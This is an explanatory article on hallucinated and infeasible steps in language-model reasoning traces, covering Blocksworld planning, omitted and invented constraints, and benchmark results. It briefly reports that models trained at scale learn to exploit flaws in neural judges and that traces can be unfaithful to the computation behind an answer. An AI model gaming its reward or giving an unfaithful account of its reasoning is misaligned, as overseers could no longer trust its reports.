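# Hallucinated and infeasible steps in chain-of-thought reasoning

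## What a reasoning trace is and how a step can break a problem's rules

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a large language model writes before its final answer. For an arithmetic problem, the steps are small calculations. For a planning problem, they are actions, and each action changes the situation from which the next one starts. People read traces to check the answer and to find out how the model reached it.

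Some of these steps break the problem's rules. A model may write down an action that the problem rules out, fail to apply a stated condition, or rely on a condition that the problem doesn't state. An action is infeasible if it cannot be carried out in the current situation, and content that a model makes up is called a hallucination. Such steps can come before correct answers as well as wrong ones, which makes them hard to interpret.

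### From worked examples to reasoning models

The present practice of having models write out their reasoning goes back to Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the prompts given to existing models without changing the models themselves. The usual method at the time, few-shot prompting, placed a few sample questions and answers before the new question. Wei and colleagues added a written solution between each sample question and its answer. In one sample, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution notes that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt gave only the answer to Roger's problem. With the written solution included, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9,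 and answered 9.

Eight samples of this kind were enough for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model to achieve the best result at the time on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited from the samples. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and scored lower than when they answered directly.

Two control experiments in the same paper tested what the written steps contribute. In one, the prompt led the model to print a row of dots before its answer, which added text but no reasoning. In the other, the reasoning came after the answer. Accuracy in both cases stayed close to that of ordinary prompting, so the benefit seems to depend on having worked steps before the answer. These results are averages, and they do not establish that the model used any particular step in any particular solution. Wei and colleagues left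 open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'" and warned that nothing guarantees a correct reasoning path.

A reasoning model writes a long trace without needing samples in the prompt, because its developers trained it to do so, usually by reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a high score more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes the procedure in unusual detail. For each question the model under training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 outputs. A set of rules then scored each output on two things, with equal weight: whether the final answer was right (or, for code, whether the program passed its tests) and whether the reasoning sat between the required markers. If output *i* received the reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, its advantage was

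$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training raised the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowered that of the others. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer along the way, and they came to include re-examination of earlier steps, often after the word "wait".

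The advantage applies to the whole output, so a trace that contains a false step but ends in the right answer earns the same accuracy reward as a sound one. DeepSeek-AI chose this deliberately. It wanted to leave the reasoning process unconstrained, and it avoided using neural networks to judge either the answer or the steps because models tend to learn to exploit the judges' flaws during large-scale training. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further training stages that added rewards for the share of the trace written in the intended language, the helpfulness of the final summary, and the harmlessness of the whole response. None of these rewards measured whether a step follows from the problem.

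A reward at the end of a trace is also an imprecise way to locate an error in the middle. Long traces run to thousands of tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a model reads and writes). *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports that the position of the first error in these traces varies widely, which makes it difficult to penalize the right step during training.

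### How a model writes a step

A language model produces a trace one token at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the problem and everything it has written so far, and one token is then drawn from that distribution. If *q* is the problem and *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>L</sub> are the tokens of the trace, the probability of the whole trace is the product

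$$p(c_1,\dots,c_L \mid q) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(c_l \mid q, c_1,\dots,c_{l-1}).$$

The probability a model assigns to a reasoning trace is a product of factors, each measuring how likely a piece of text is as a continuation. No separate factor measures whether a step is allowed. Training may well have made steps that follow the rules more probable than steps that break them, and a capable model will often write only allowed steps, but ordinary generation includes no separate check that compares a finished step with the problem and rejects it if it breaks the rules. In *Constraints-of-Thought*, Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025) describe chain-of-thought reasoning as free-form text "without an executable mechanism to enforce feasibility". When a reasoning model writes that it will double-check its work, the check is more tokens from the same process and can go wrong in the same way.

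The software developer Armin Ronacher makes a similar point about the traces of reasoning models, which he says "really are just text" that the model writes into a scratchpad before its answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls chain-of-thought text "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning" and advises readers to judge a reasoning model by its success on the task and by verification rather than by the number of intermediate tokens it writes.

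Checking individual steps requires the full trace, which the leading companies seldom provide. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can process raw traces from gpt-oss, the company's openly released models, and says that its hosted models do not currently offer this feature. Anthropic returns a summary of the trace for its Claude 4 models. For Claude 5 and later, it leaves the text out by default, and developers must request a summary to see anything. A summary may keep the main ideas but omit the one step that broke a rule. This is the main reason step-by-step studies rely so heavily on open models, many of them small, and why the error rates they report may not apply to the strongest systems.

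### A problem with four blocks

Planning puzzles are convenient for studying wrong steps because they have few rules, which a computer can apply exactly. The best known is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives the usual version, with separate actions for picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking. A simpler version combines lifting and placing into one move, and a four-block problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

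Blocks A, B and D stand on the table, and C stands on A. Each move takes one block and sets it on the table or on another block. The moved block and any block it is placed on must be clear, meaning that nothing stands on them. The goal is to have A on B. An extra rule forbids placing C on the table.

The solution takes two moves. C goes onto D, which frees A, and then A goes onto B.

| Moment | Where the blocks are | Clear blocks |
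|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B and D on the table, C on A | B, C, D |
| After C moves onto D | A, B and D on the table, C on D | A, B, C |
| After A moves onto B | B and D on the table, A on B, C on D | A, C |

Each row of the table describes a *state*, meaning what is true after the steps taken so far. Formally, as in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), a state assigns true or false to every basic statement about the blocks, such as "C is on A" or "B is clear".

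A *precondition* is a fact that must hold in the current state before an action may take place. Moving A onto B has two preconditions, that A is clear and that B is clear. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, use the planning field's standard notation, in which an action has a precondition, which is true or false in a given state, and an effect, which turns that state into the next one. A plan then generates a chain of states, and it solves the problem if every precondition holds when its action comes up and the last state satisfies the goal.

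A *constraint* is any condition that the problem places on a step or on the final answer, so the preconditions, the goal and the ban on putting C on the table are all constraints. Huang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a short text added to a task description that restricts what a plan may do. The ban on C is also a constraint in their sense. One of their examples requires whoever moves the red block to move the yellow block immediately afterwards.

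A plan can also obey every rule without reaching the goal. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, call a plan valid if it violates no constraint of the domain, successful if it is valid and reaches the goal, and optimal if it does so in the fewest steps. Moving C onto D and then stopping is valid but not successful. Moving C onto B, then onto D, and then A onto B is successful but not optimal, because it takes one more move than necessary. A study that reports only how many problems a model solved would group the unfinished plan with plans that break the rules.

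A *verifier* is a program or model that checks a step or an answer against the constraints. For planning problems, researchers commonly use VAL, a program that simulates a plan action by action and checks that each action's preconditions hold and that the plan reaches the goal.

### Three ways to get it wrong

An *invalid step* is one that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. Three kinds are possible in the four-block problem.

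Suppose a trace begins by moving A onto B. This is an *infeasible step*, since C is still standing on A and the precondition fails. At the start there are seven physically possible moves (B, C or D onto one of the other two, and C onto the table), and none of them moves A. Kumar and Cohen locate an error of this kind by simulation. With *a*<sub>i</sub> for the action at position *i*, *s*<sub>i</sub> for the state just before it and 𝒜(*s*<sub>i</sub>) for the set of actions possible in that state, the first failure is

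$$i^* = \min\{\, i : a_i \notin \mathcal{A}(s_i) \,\}.$$

They do not interpret anything after an impossible move, because that move leaves the next state undefined and the following move is then neither valid nor invalid. Counting every later oddity as another error would exaggerate how often the model went wrong.

Now suppose the trace moves C onto the table and then A onto B. Both moves are physically possible, and A ends up on B. The trace has an *omitted constraint*, a condition stated in the problem that the model never applies, or applies once and then drops. A verifier that checks only the general preconditions and the goal will accept this plan. To catch the error, somebody has to add the ban on C to the verifier's rules. Huang and colleagues do this by supplying formal code for each constraint in their benchmark. A count of omitted constraints will therefore miss any that are not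 in the verifier's rules.

The last trace contains no plan. It includes the claim that D must stay clear, which leaves C nowhere to go, and ends with the verdict that the problem is impossible. The verdict follows from the claim. To put A on B, C has to be off both of them, which leaves only the table and D, and if both are out of bounds, the goal is unreachable. But the problem has no rule that D must stay clear. This is an *invented constraint*, a condition or fact that is treated as given in the trace although it is not stated in the problem. Simulation is little help here because there are no moves to simulate, and the surest way to refute the verdict is to give a plan that works. A verdict of "impossible" can also be correct, since Huang and colleagues deliberately allow some problems without a solution, including one in which the goal is a stack of two blocks but no stack may ever be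 more than one block high.

The same terms apply to arithmetic, where the state is the set of quantities calculated so far. Wei and colleagues show PaLM 62B's solution to a question about a $40 grocery bill with a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. The model added the fee and the delivery charge to the bill but omitted a constraint, the tip, so it answered $53 instead of $57.

### Whether a step is correct and whether it produced the answer

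All of these errors concern how a step relates to the problem, so a reader can confirm them by comparing the trace with the problem, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

A trace is *faithful* if the model produced its answer through the stated steps, whether or not those steps are correct. Even a trace without mistakes can therefore be unfaithful, because it may describe steps the model did not take. Wei and colleagues allowed for this in 2022, when they wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer and that fully describing the underlying computation remained an open question.

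The four-block problem shows how the two questions differ. If a trace puts C on the table and the final answer lists the same forbidden move, the wrong step has led to a wrong answer. This is *error propagation*, and it is natural, but not necessary, to infer that the model relied on the step it had written. If the trace puts C on the table but the final answer moves C onto D, the model has reached the correct answer without marking the earlier step as wrong. This is *silent recovery*. The model may have detected the error without reporting it, or the written step may never have influenced the answer. Readers cannot tell which happened from the text alone.

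A trace can be logically sound without being faithful, that is, without describing the computation that produced the answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), on the American law school admission test, holds that the trace reveals whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or "merely arrived at it". This is true only if the trace is faithful, which a reader cannot establish by checking its logic. A correct answer does not establish soundness or faithfulness either. A model can reach one after a wrong step, as LaMDA 137B did in two of the 50 correct solutions that Wei and colleagues read, or by a computation that its written steps do not describe.

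## Infeasible steps in planning problems

Sets of facts make the definition of an infeasible step exact. Let *s* be the set of facts that are true in the current state, and let pre(*a*) be the set of preconditions of the action *a*. The action also makes some facts true, add(*a*), and makes others false, del(*a*). When all the preconditions hold, the next state is

$$s' = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a) \quad \text{if } \text{pre}(a) \subseteq s.$$

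An infeasible step takes *a* in *s* although pre(*a*) ⊈ *s*, which means that at least one required fact is missing.

In the usual version of Blocksworld, the four actions have these preconditions and effects:

| Action | Must hold before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | *x* is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds *x* | *x* is clear, *x* is on the table, hand is empty |
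| Put down *x* | Hand holds *x* | *x* is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds *x* |
| Stack *x* on *y* | Hand holds *x*, *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds *x*, *y* is clear |
| Unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds *x*, *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, hand is empty |

*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) gives an example of an invalid plan that starts with three blocks on the table and an empty hand, then tries to stack block A without picking it up. The step fails because the hand must be holding A. The plan checker VAL can diagnose such failures automatically. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which covers Blocksworld, two transport domains and server management, VAL reports the first failing step of each plan and its unmet preconditions.

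A step can also satisfy every precondition and still be a bad one. In Blocksworld, such a step only adds extra moves, since the arm can reverse any move it makes. In Sokoban, it can make the puzzle unsolvable. The player pushes boxes around a grid and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, even if its goal square is elsewhere. Because the push is legal, it is poor strategy and should not be counted as an invalid step.

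### How one missed effect breaks later steps

A model that writes a plan has to keep track of what each action changes. If it misses an effect, it continues planning from an outdated state. The preconditions of an action *a* can then hold in the state *ŝ* assumed in the trace (pre(*a*) ⊆ *ŝ*) even though the action is infeasible in the true state *s*.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, plans how to rearrange colored blocks. The later part of its plan is as follows.

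| Plan step | Action | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Put orange down on the table | Yes |
| 5 | Pick up red | Yes |
| 6 | Stack red on orange | Yes, and orange is no longer clear |
| 7 | Pick up yellow | Yes |
| 8 | Stack yellow on blue | Yes |
| 9 | Pick up orange | No, because red is on top of it |
| 10 | Stack orange on yellow | No, because the hand does not hold orange |

Step 6 is legal, but it means orange is no longer clear, and the model had lost track of this by step 9. There it correctly noted that orange was on the table, one of the three preconditions for picking it up, but it did not check whether orange was clear. Step 10 then depends on a block that the arm never lifted. The model declared the goal reached without going back to step 6. Under Kumar and Cohen's rule of stopping at the first impossible move, this plan contains one error, at step 9.

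### Blocksworld and the models of 2024

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether written reasoning helped models plan at all. They used GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were leading models at the time but lacked the reinforcement learning that produces today's long traces. Their main comparison used a very easy kind of Blocksworld problem, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal specifies. They translated each answer into formal notation and checked it with VAL.

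The researchers varied how general the worked examples in the prompt were. The most general prompt had no examples, only the phrase "let's think step by step". The second used what they called a progression proof, which could in principle serve any planning domain. For every action, the example listed the current state, the reason the preconditions held, and the resulting state. The third prompt demonstrated how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. The fourth covered only problems that start with all blocks on the table, with example stacks of two and three blocks. The narrowest covered only stacks in alphabetical order, and the researchers tested it on problems of that kind.

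The share of valid, goal-reaching plans on 261 of the table-to-stack problems was:

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| General Blocksworld examples, no reasoning | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Procedure for all of Blocksworld | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
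| Table-to-stack examples, no reasoning | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Table-to-stack examples with reasoning | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

The progression proof results are the most informative about infeasible steps because the examples demonstrated the precondition checks that prevent them. Yet the two GPT models performed about the same as they did with plain examples, and Claude 3 Opus did much worse. Seeing these checks in an example was evidently not enough to make the models produce valid plans.

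Accuracy also fell sharply with every prompt as the stack grew. Even on the problems it was designed for, each prompt helped only with stacks of a few blocks, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem. Sampling five answers and keeping the most common plan did not help. For most problems the five plans were all different, so usually none was most common, and GPT-4-Turbo's score with the table-to-stack prompt fell from 40.6% to 24.5%.

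Stechly and colleagues then repeated the exercise on simpler tasks that they could lengthen at will. Accuracy at tracking a coin through a series of flips stayed above 90% until problems reached 31 steps, but performance did not hold up when models joined the last letters of a list of words or simplified nested arithmetic expressions. As a control for the arithmetic task, the researchers tested five models on the 118 calculations that combine two single-digit numbers into another single-digit number, and all five got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five, still failed on long expressions made of these calculations, so the researchers inferred that accumulated calculation errors were not the cause. Other errors could still have accumulated, because a long expression also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest correctly, which the control did not test.

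They concluded that chain-of-thought examples do not teach a model a general procedure, and thought the gains were better explained by the model matching the pattern of a sufficiently similar example. The decline with stack size supports this view. The comparison between prompts is less clear-cut than their text suggests. They write that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near GPT-4's best result, but in their own table the procedure for all of Blocksworld reached 51.3% against 59.3%, and for Claude 3 Opus it did better than the most specific prompt. The study also reports only whether each plan succeeded, not how many failures broke a precondition and how many stopped short of the goal.

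### Locating the bad step inside a trace

Finding an infeasible step automatically is harder in a trace than in a finished plan, because a trace contains false starts, repetitions and remarks as well as actions. Li and colleagues use a language model to label what each step does and an ordinary program to track the state.

The labeling model, or parser, is Qwen3.8-27B. It assigns every step one of seven operations: deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying an earlier result, pruning (rejecting) one, confirming an answer, restating something already known, or adding no content, like "let me see". The parser also translates the content into a fixed notation, so that two sentences with the same meaning get the same label. It labels each step five times, and the majority label is used. It never receives a summary of the state, because the program works that out.

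The program, which the researchers call the engine, builds a tree. Each node holds an intermediate result and the state at that point, such as the positions of the blocks. A derivation adds a node below the one it depends on, an assumption opens a new branch, and a rejection closes one. The same labels always produce the same tree.

At each node the engine can run three tests, which the researchers call oracles:

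- sound(*v*, *f*) tests whether the result *f* follows from the state at node *v* and the rules of the problem.
- viable(*v*) tests whether a correct solution is still reachable from *v*. For planning problems, the engine runs a planner from that state.
- accept(*a*) tests whether a committed answer *a* is correct and complete.

Distinguishing soundness from viability separates steps that break the rules from legal steps that make the goal unreachable. In the 24 Game, the player combines four numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, multiplying the two threes is sound but not viable, because it leaves 9, 8 and 8, which cannot make 24.

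The researchers call a derivation infeasible if it fails the soundness test. Such a derivation is an invalid step in the sense used here, which is a broader category than an infeasible action. In one 24 Game trace, with the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10, the model computed 6 / (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. Its check found that the 4 was unused but did not detect the second 8. In an example from ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, the model wrote that a clue kept Bob out of house 5 and put him there four steps later. It then checked a different clue, which was satisfied, and never caught the error.

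### How often invalid steps occur, and what happens to them

The main corpus consists of 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B, three per problem. It covers 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles, 1,362 solvable 24 Game problems and 1,664 questions from the planning benchmark PlanBench, excluding 40 problems per task that Li and colleagues had used to develop the method. The PlanBench questions came from Blocksworld, a warehouse domain called Depots, and versions of Blocksworld and a delivery domain that use misleading or meaningless names. The researchers replayed each final plan action by action and accepted any that worked. They found that 25.6% of the plans were valid, but only 15.2% matched the benchmark's own solution.

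| Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 70.2% | 78.0% | 25.6% |
| Invalid steps per 100 steps | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Traces with at least one invalid step | 60% | 56% | 96% |
| Invalid steps the model never checked | 59.1% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| Invalid steps caught by the first later check | 4.7% | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| Invalid steps passed by the first later check | 36.2% | 31.7% | 29.1% |
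| Wrong answers that depend on an invalid step | 35% | 65% | 79% |
| Correct answers that depend on an invalid step | 15% | 1% | 13% |

A footnote to the PlanBench figures on checking adds that the remaining 0.1% of cases were mixed.

About one step in a hundred is invalid on each task, but traces are long, and only 4% of PlanBench traces had no invalid steps. About a quarter of PlanBench traces ended in a valid plan, so at least four in five of these successful traces must have contained an invalid step too. Most invalid steps did no lasting damage, since only 9% of them were part of the chain of results from which the model built its final plan.

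When an invalid step enters that chain, the answer is usually wrong. On PlanBench, 79% of wrong plans depended on an invalid step, so broken rules accounted for far more failures than plans that stopped too early. The 13% of correct plans that also depended on one are harder to interpret. The model may have corrected the error without showing it before writing the final plan, or the parser or engine may have misread the trace. The published figures do not separate these two possibilities.

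The researchers also estimated how strongly an invalid step anywhere in the trace predicts a wrong answer. Comparing traces of the same length on the same task, and excluding those that hit the length limit, they found an odds ratio of 2.90 (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.60). If a trace without an invalid step had a 50% chance of being wrong, a comparable trace with one would have about a 74% chance. The ratio was higher, at 4.57, when they compared attempts at the same problem, which keeps hard problems from inflating the ratio by producing both invalid steps and wrong answers. This comparison used only the 785 problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The association was not significant on ZebraLogic, where most failures came from hitting the length limit and only 82 traces in the test set ended in a wrong answer.

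The model's own checks often failed to catch invalid steps. On PlanBench, it later checked about 60% of its invalid steps, but approved almost half of those on the first check. On ZebraLogic, it approved 89% on the first check. Among PlanBench verdicts that contradicted what the model had already written, 65.6% were false rejections and 34.4% were false approvals. The model returned to only 1.5% of the branches it wrongly rejected, and the work it did elsewhere took up a median of 37% of the trace. However, these rejections did not make a wrong answer more likely, presumably because the model could often find another route.

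About three quarters of invalid steps violated something the model had established within the previous ten steps, as with the orange block, so the text needed to detect the error was nearby. A model that checks a step badly may still have the relevant information in its network. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* reports that models trained on plans may represent valid and invalid actions differently inside the network even when the probabilities they assign to those actions do not distinguish them.

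### How far to trust the labels

These figures depend on the parser and engine reading the traces correctly. Four volunteer researchers in language processing reviewed a sample of flagged steps, each shown with its surrounding text, and confirmed 27 of the 34 infeasible derivations (79%). Li and colleagues also report results for the wider category of unsupported deductions, which adds premature answers and false verdicts. Precision, the share of flagged steps that the reviewers confirmed, was 78%, and recall, the share of confirmed errors that the method had flagged, was 80%.

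They compared this with a process reward model, a network trained to score each step of a solution for correctness. The reward model reached 9% on both measures. In one ZebraLogic trace, it missed a step that contradicted the reasoning model's assumption and flagged the later step that correctly withdrew the assumption.

The gap in precision is large enough to be convincing, but the recall figures make the new method look better than it is. Reviewers saw only steps that at least one method had flagged, so these figures exclude errors that every method missed. The new method had flagged 35 of the 44 confirmed errors. The researchers also tested the process reward model outside mathematics, the domain it was trained on, and let it flag only the lowest-scoring 1 to 2% of steps.

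The parser's accuracy of at least 89% on every task needs a similar qualification. A stronger language model and a panel of model judges produced the reference labels, with humans settling disagreements, and the researchers developed and tested the parser on the same 120 traces. The researchers say a review on fresh traces is in progress.

The researchers state three limits. They tuned and tested the parser only on the Qwen3 family, so another family would require new tuning and validation before anyone could trust the counts. The method also needs problems with checkable answers and a finite number of possibilities, which excludes mathematical proofs and open-ended work. Nobody has yet tested whether acting on the labels, for example by prompting a check at a risky moment, reduces errors. The researchers add that the labels describe how a step relates to a tracked state and are not ground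 truth about why a model reasons as it does.

Among Qwen3 models, the share of valid PlanBench plans rose with size, from 2.6% at 1.7 billion parameters to 25.6% at 8 billion and 57.1% at 32 billion. The rate of invalid reasoning steps across the three tasks fell by about a third from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters but did not fall further at 32 billion, so better final plans do not necessarily mean fewer invalid steps. The invalid-step rates pool all three tasks, with only 80 to 88 problems per task, so the pattern on PlanBench alone may differ.

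### Leading models and automatic plan checkers

The 2024 conclusion about final plans no longer holds for the strongest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Each model received the formal rules, two examples from other domains and a checklist, which included a reminder that every action must be applicable in the state where it is taken. The models had one attempt per problem and no tools. The plan validator VAL checked every plan.

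The researchers prepared a second version of each problem in which random strings replaced all the names of actions, objects and relations. The rules stay the same, so conventional planners are unaffected, but a model can no longer draw on what "stack" or "truck" normally means.

| System | All 360 problems, normal names | All 360 problems, random names | 45 Blocksworld problems, normal names | 45 Blocksworld problems, random names |
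|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 28 | 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than either Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, or LAMA, a common baseline. The two planners each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5's longest had 1,729 steps, all feasible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model must eventually break a rule if the plan is long enough. However, length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based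 Agents against Formal Semantics* points out that a long plan may repeat one simple pattern, while a short Blocksworld plan requires the solver to handle goals that interfere with each other. GPT-5's longest plan came from a domain about moving passengers by elevator.

Some of the older weakness remains. With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems and GPT-5 26% fewer, though Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 solved problems to 3, although renaming the actions would not affect a solver that worked purely from the stated preconditions. Even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the result with random names is not a pure test of rule-following, because the model often identified the disguised domain in its reasoning text from the structure of the rules, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But it never identified four of the other domains, and it solved only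 seven fewer problems across those four, so recognition cannot be the main explanation for its small drop. The gains are also uneven across domains. On Rovers, in which the solver coordinates planetary vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems and LAMA solved 34.

A conventional planner that cannot solve a problem in time returns no plan, whereas a language model may return an invalid plan that looks valid. Corrêa and colleagues discarded such plans and counted the problems as unsolved. They do not separate Gemini 3.1 Pro's 115 failures into plans that broke a precondition, plans that missed the goal and attempts that never reached an answer.

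La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results for recent models on PlanBench in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Without outside tools, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97% and 99% on four groups of problems. GPT-5.4 scored 49% on Logistics, 33% on a Blocksworld variant with misleading names, 21% on Depots and 7% on a disguised version of Logistics. On their own, the GPT-5.4 figures suggest that the failures of 2024 persist in at least one leading model family.

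The grading makes that reading unsafe, and the results that VAL checked are the better guide. The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan corresponded to a reference solution, rather than running the plans through a checker. Such a judge can reject a valid plan that takes a different route. The difference can be large, as with Qwen3-32B, where 57.1% of its PlanBench plans were valid but only 27.5% matched the reference exactly. GPT-5-mini also averaged 77% on the same four groups without tools, far above GPT-5.4's average of 28%, which suggests a difference in settings or grading more than a real gap in planning ability.

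These results still concern only final plans. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning text to see which strategies it used and whether it recognized a domain, but they did not check the individual steps. In the Qwen3-8B traces, most successful PlanBench attempts contained at least one invalid step, and checking only the final plan would have missed every invalid step the model had abandoned.

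## Constraints that are left out and constraints that are made up

VAL can catch an infeasible step because it has the domain's rules in formal notation. Requests in ordinary language add other conditions, such as a budget or a ban on commas, and a model can mishandle them without taking an impossible action. It may omit a stated condition or invent one.

Omission and invention have opposite effects. Let *C* be the set of constraints in the problem and Sol(*C*) the set of answers that satisfy all of them. Dropping a constraint *c* can only enlarge the set of acceptable answers, and adding a constraint *d* can only shrink it:

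$$\text{Sol}(C) \subseteq \text{Sol}(C \setminus \{c\}), \qquad \text{Sol}(C \cup \{d\}) \subseteq \text{Sol}(C).$$

A model may give an invalid answer if it omits a constraint, or reject valid answers if it invents one. If the invented constraint rules out every answer, the model will declare a solvable problem impossible. In the four-block problem, ignoring the ban on putting C on the table allowed a forbidden plan, while the invented requirement that D stay clear ruled out every plan.

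Either error can also go unnoticed. An answer may satisfy an omitted constraint by luck, and a model that invents a constraint may still find a correct answer. If the problem is impossible, inventing a constraint doesn't change the correct verdict, but omitting one can lead the model to give an invalid solution. A benchmark needs both solvable and unsolvable problems to reveal both errors.

### Omitting a condition or applying it wrongly

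Suppose a trip has a budget of $500. A model that never adds up the costs has omitted the constraint. A model that adds them up and gets $480 when the true total is $580 has applied the constraint wrongly. Both plans are over budget, so the final answer alone doesn't show which error occurred. The two errors need different fixes, since a calculator would help only the second model. The first may reason flawlessly from the conditions it kept. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper on writing out a model of the problem before solving it, similarly attributes many reasoning errors to incomplete models of the problem rather than to faulty inference.

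In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted left-out and made-up constraints separately. Their benchmark has 467 practical planning problems, such as staff rosters, exam timetables and delivery routes, and each prompt contains everything needed to solve the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judged each answer against a checklist of the problem's requirements. An answer counts as a full solution only if it satisfies every item.

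The strongest model tested, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, satisfied 92% of checklist items on average but fully solved only 63% of the problems. A small error rate per item adds up over a long checklist. If a model satisfied each item independently with probability 0.92, it would pass a 15-item checklist only 0.92<sup>15</sup> ≈ 29% of the time. GPT-5.4 actually solved 40% of problems with 15 or more items, compared with 63.4% of those with two to six.

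The researchers then gave each failed answer one primary error type, except for refusals and blank answers. The table lists the three types that concern constraints and state. The other failures had the wrong format or lacked a required explanation.

| Model | Problems fully solved | Failures: omitted constraint | Failures: wrong calculation or assignment | Failures: lost track of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
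| GPT-5.4 (highest setting) | 63.2% | 15.1% | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 19.9% | 60.9% | 8.7% |
| Seed-2.0-pro (high) | 44.3% | 14.8% | 67.1% | 6.3% |
| Hy3-Preview | 36.2% | 10.7% | 74.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-plus (thinking) | 34.0% | 14.2% | 70.1% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 11.6% | 73.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 11.7% | 71.0% | 8.5% |
| Hy2.1 | 24.6% | 11.4% | 74.0% | 7.1% |
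| Seed-1.8 | 22.4% | 9.4% | 75.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-30B (mixture of experts) | 12.2% | 12.0% | 75.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.3% | 4.2% | 83.5% | 6.3% |

Wrong calculations and assignments were the most common error for every model, at 60.9% to 83.5% of classified failures. Omitted constraints made up 4.2% to 19.9%. When models failed on these problems, they had usually taken the constraints into account but got the numbers, times or allocations wrong.

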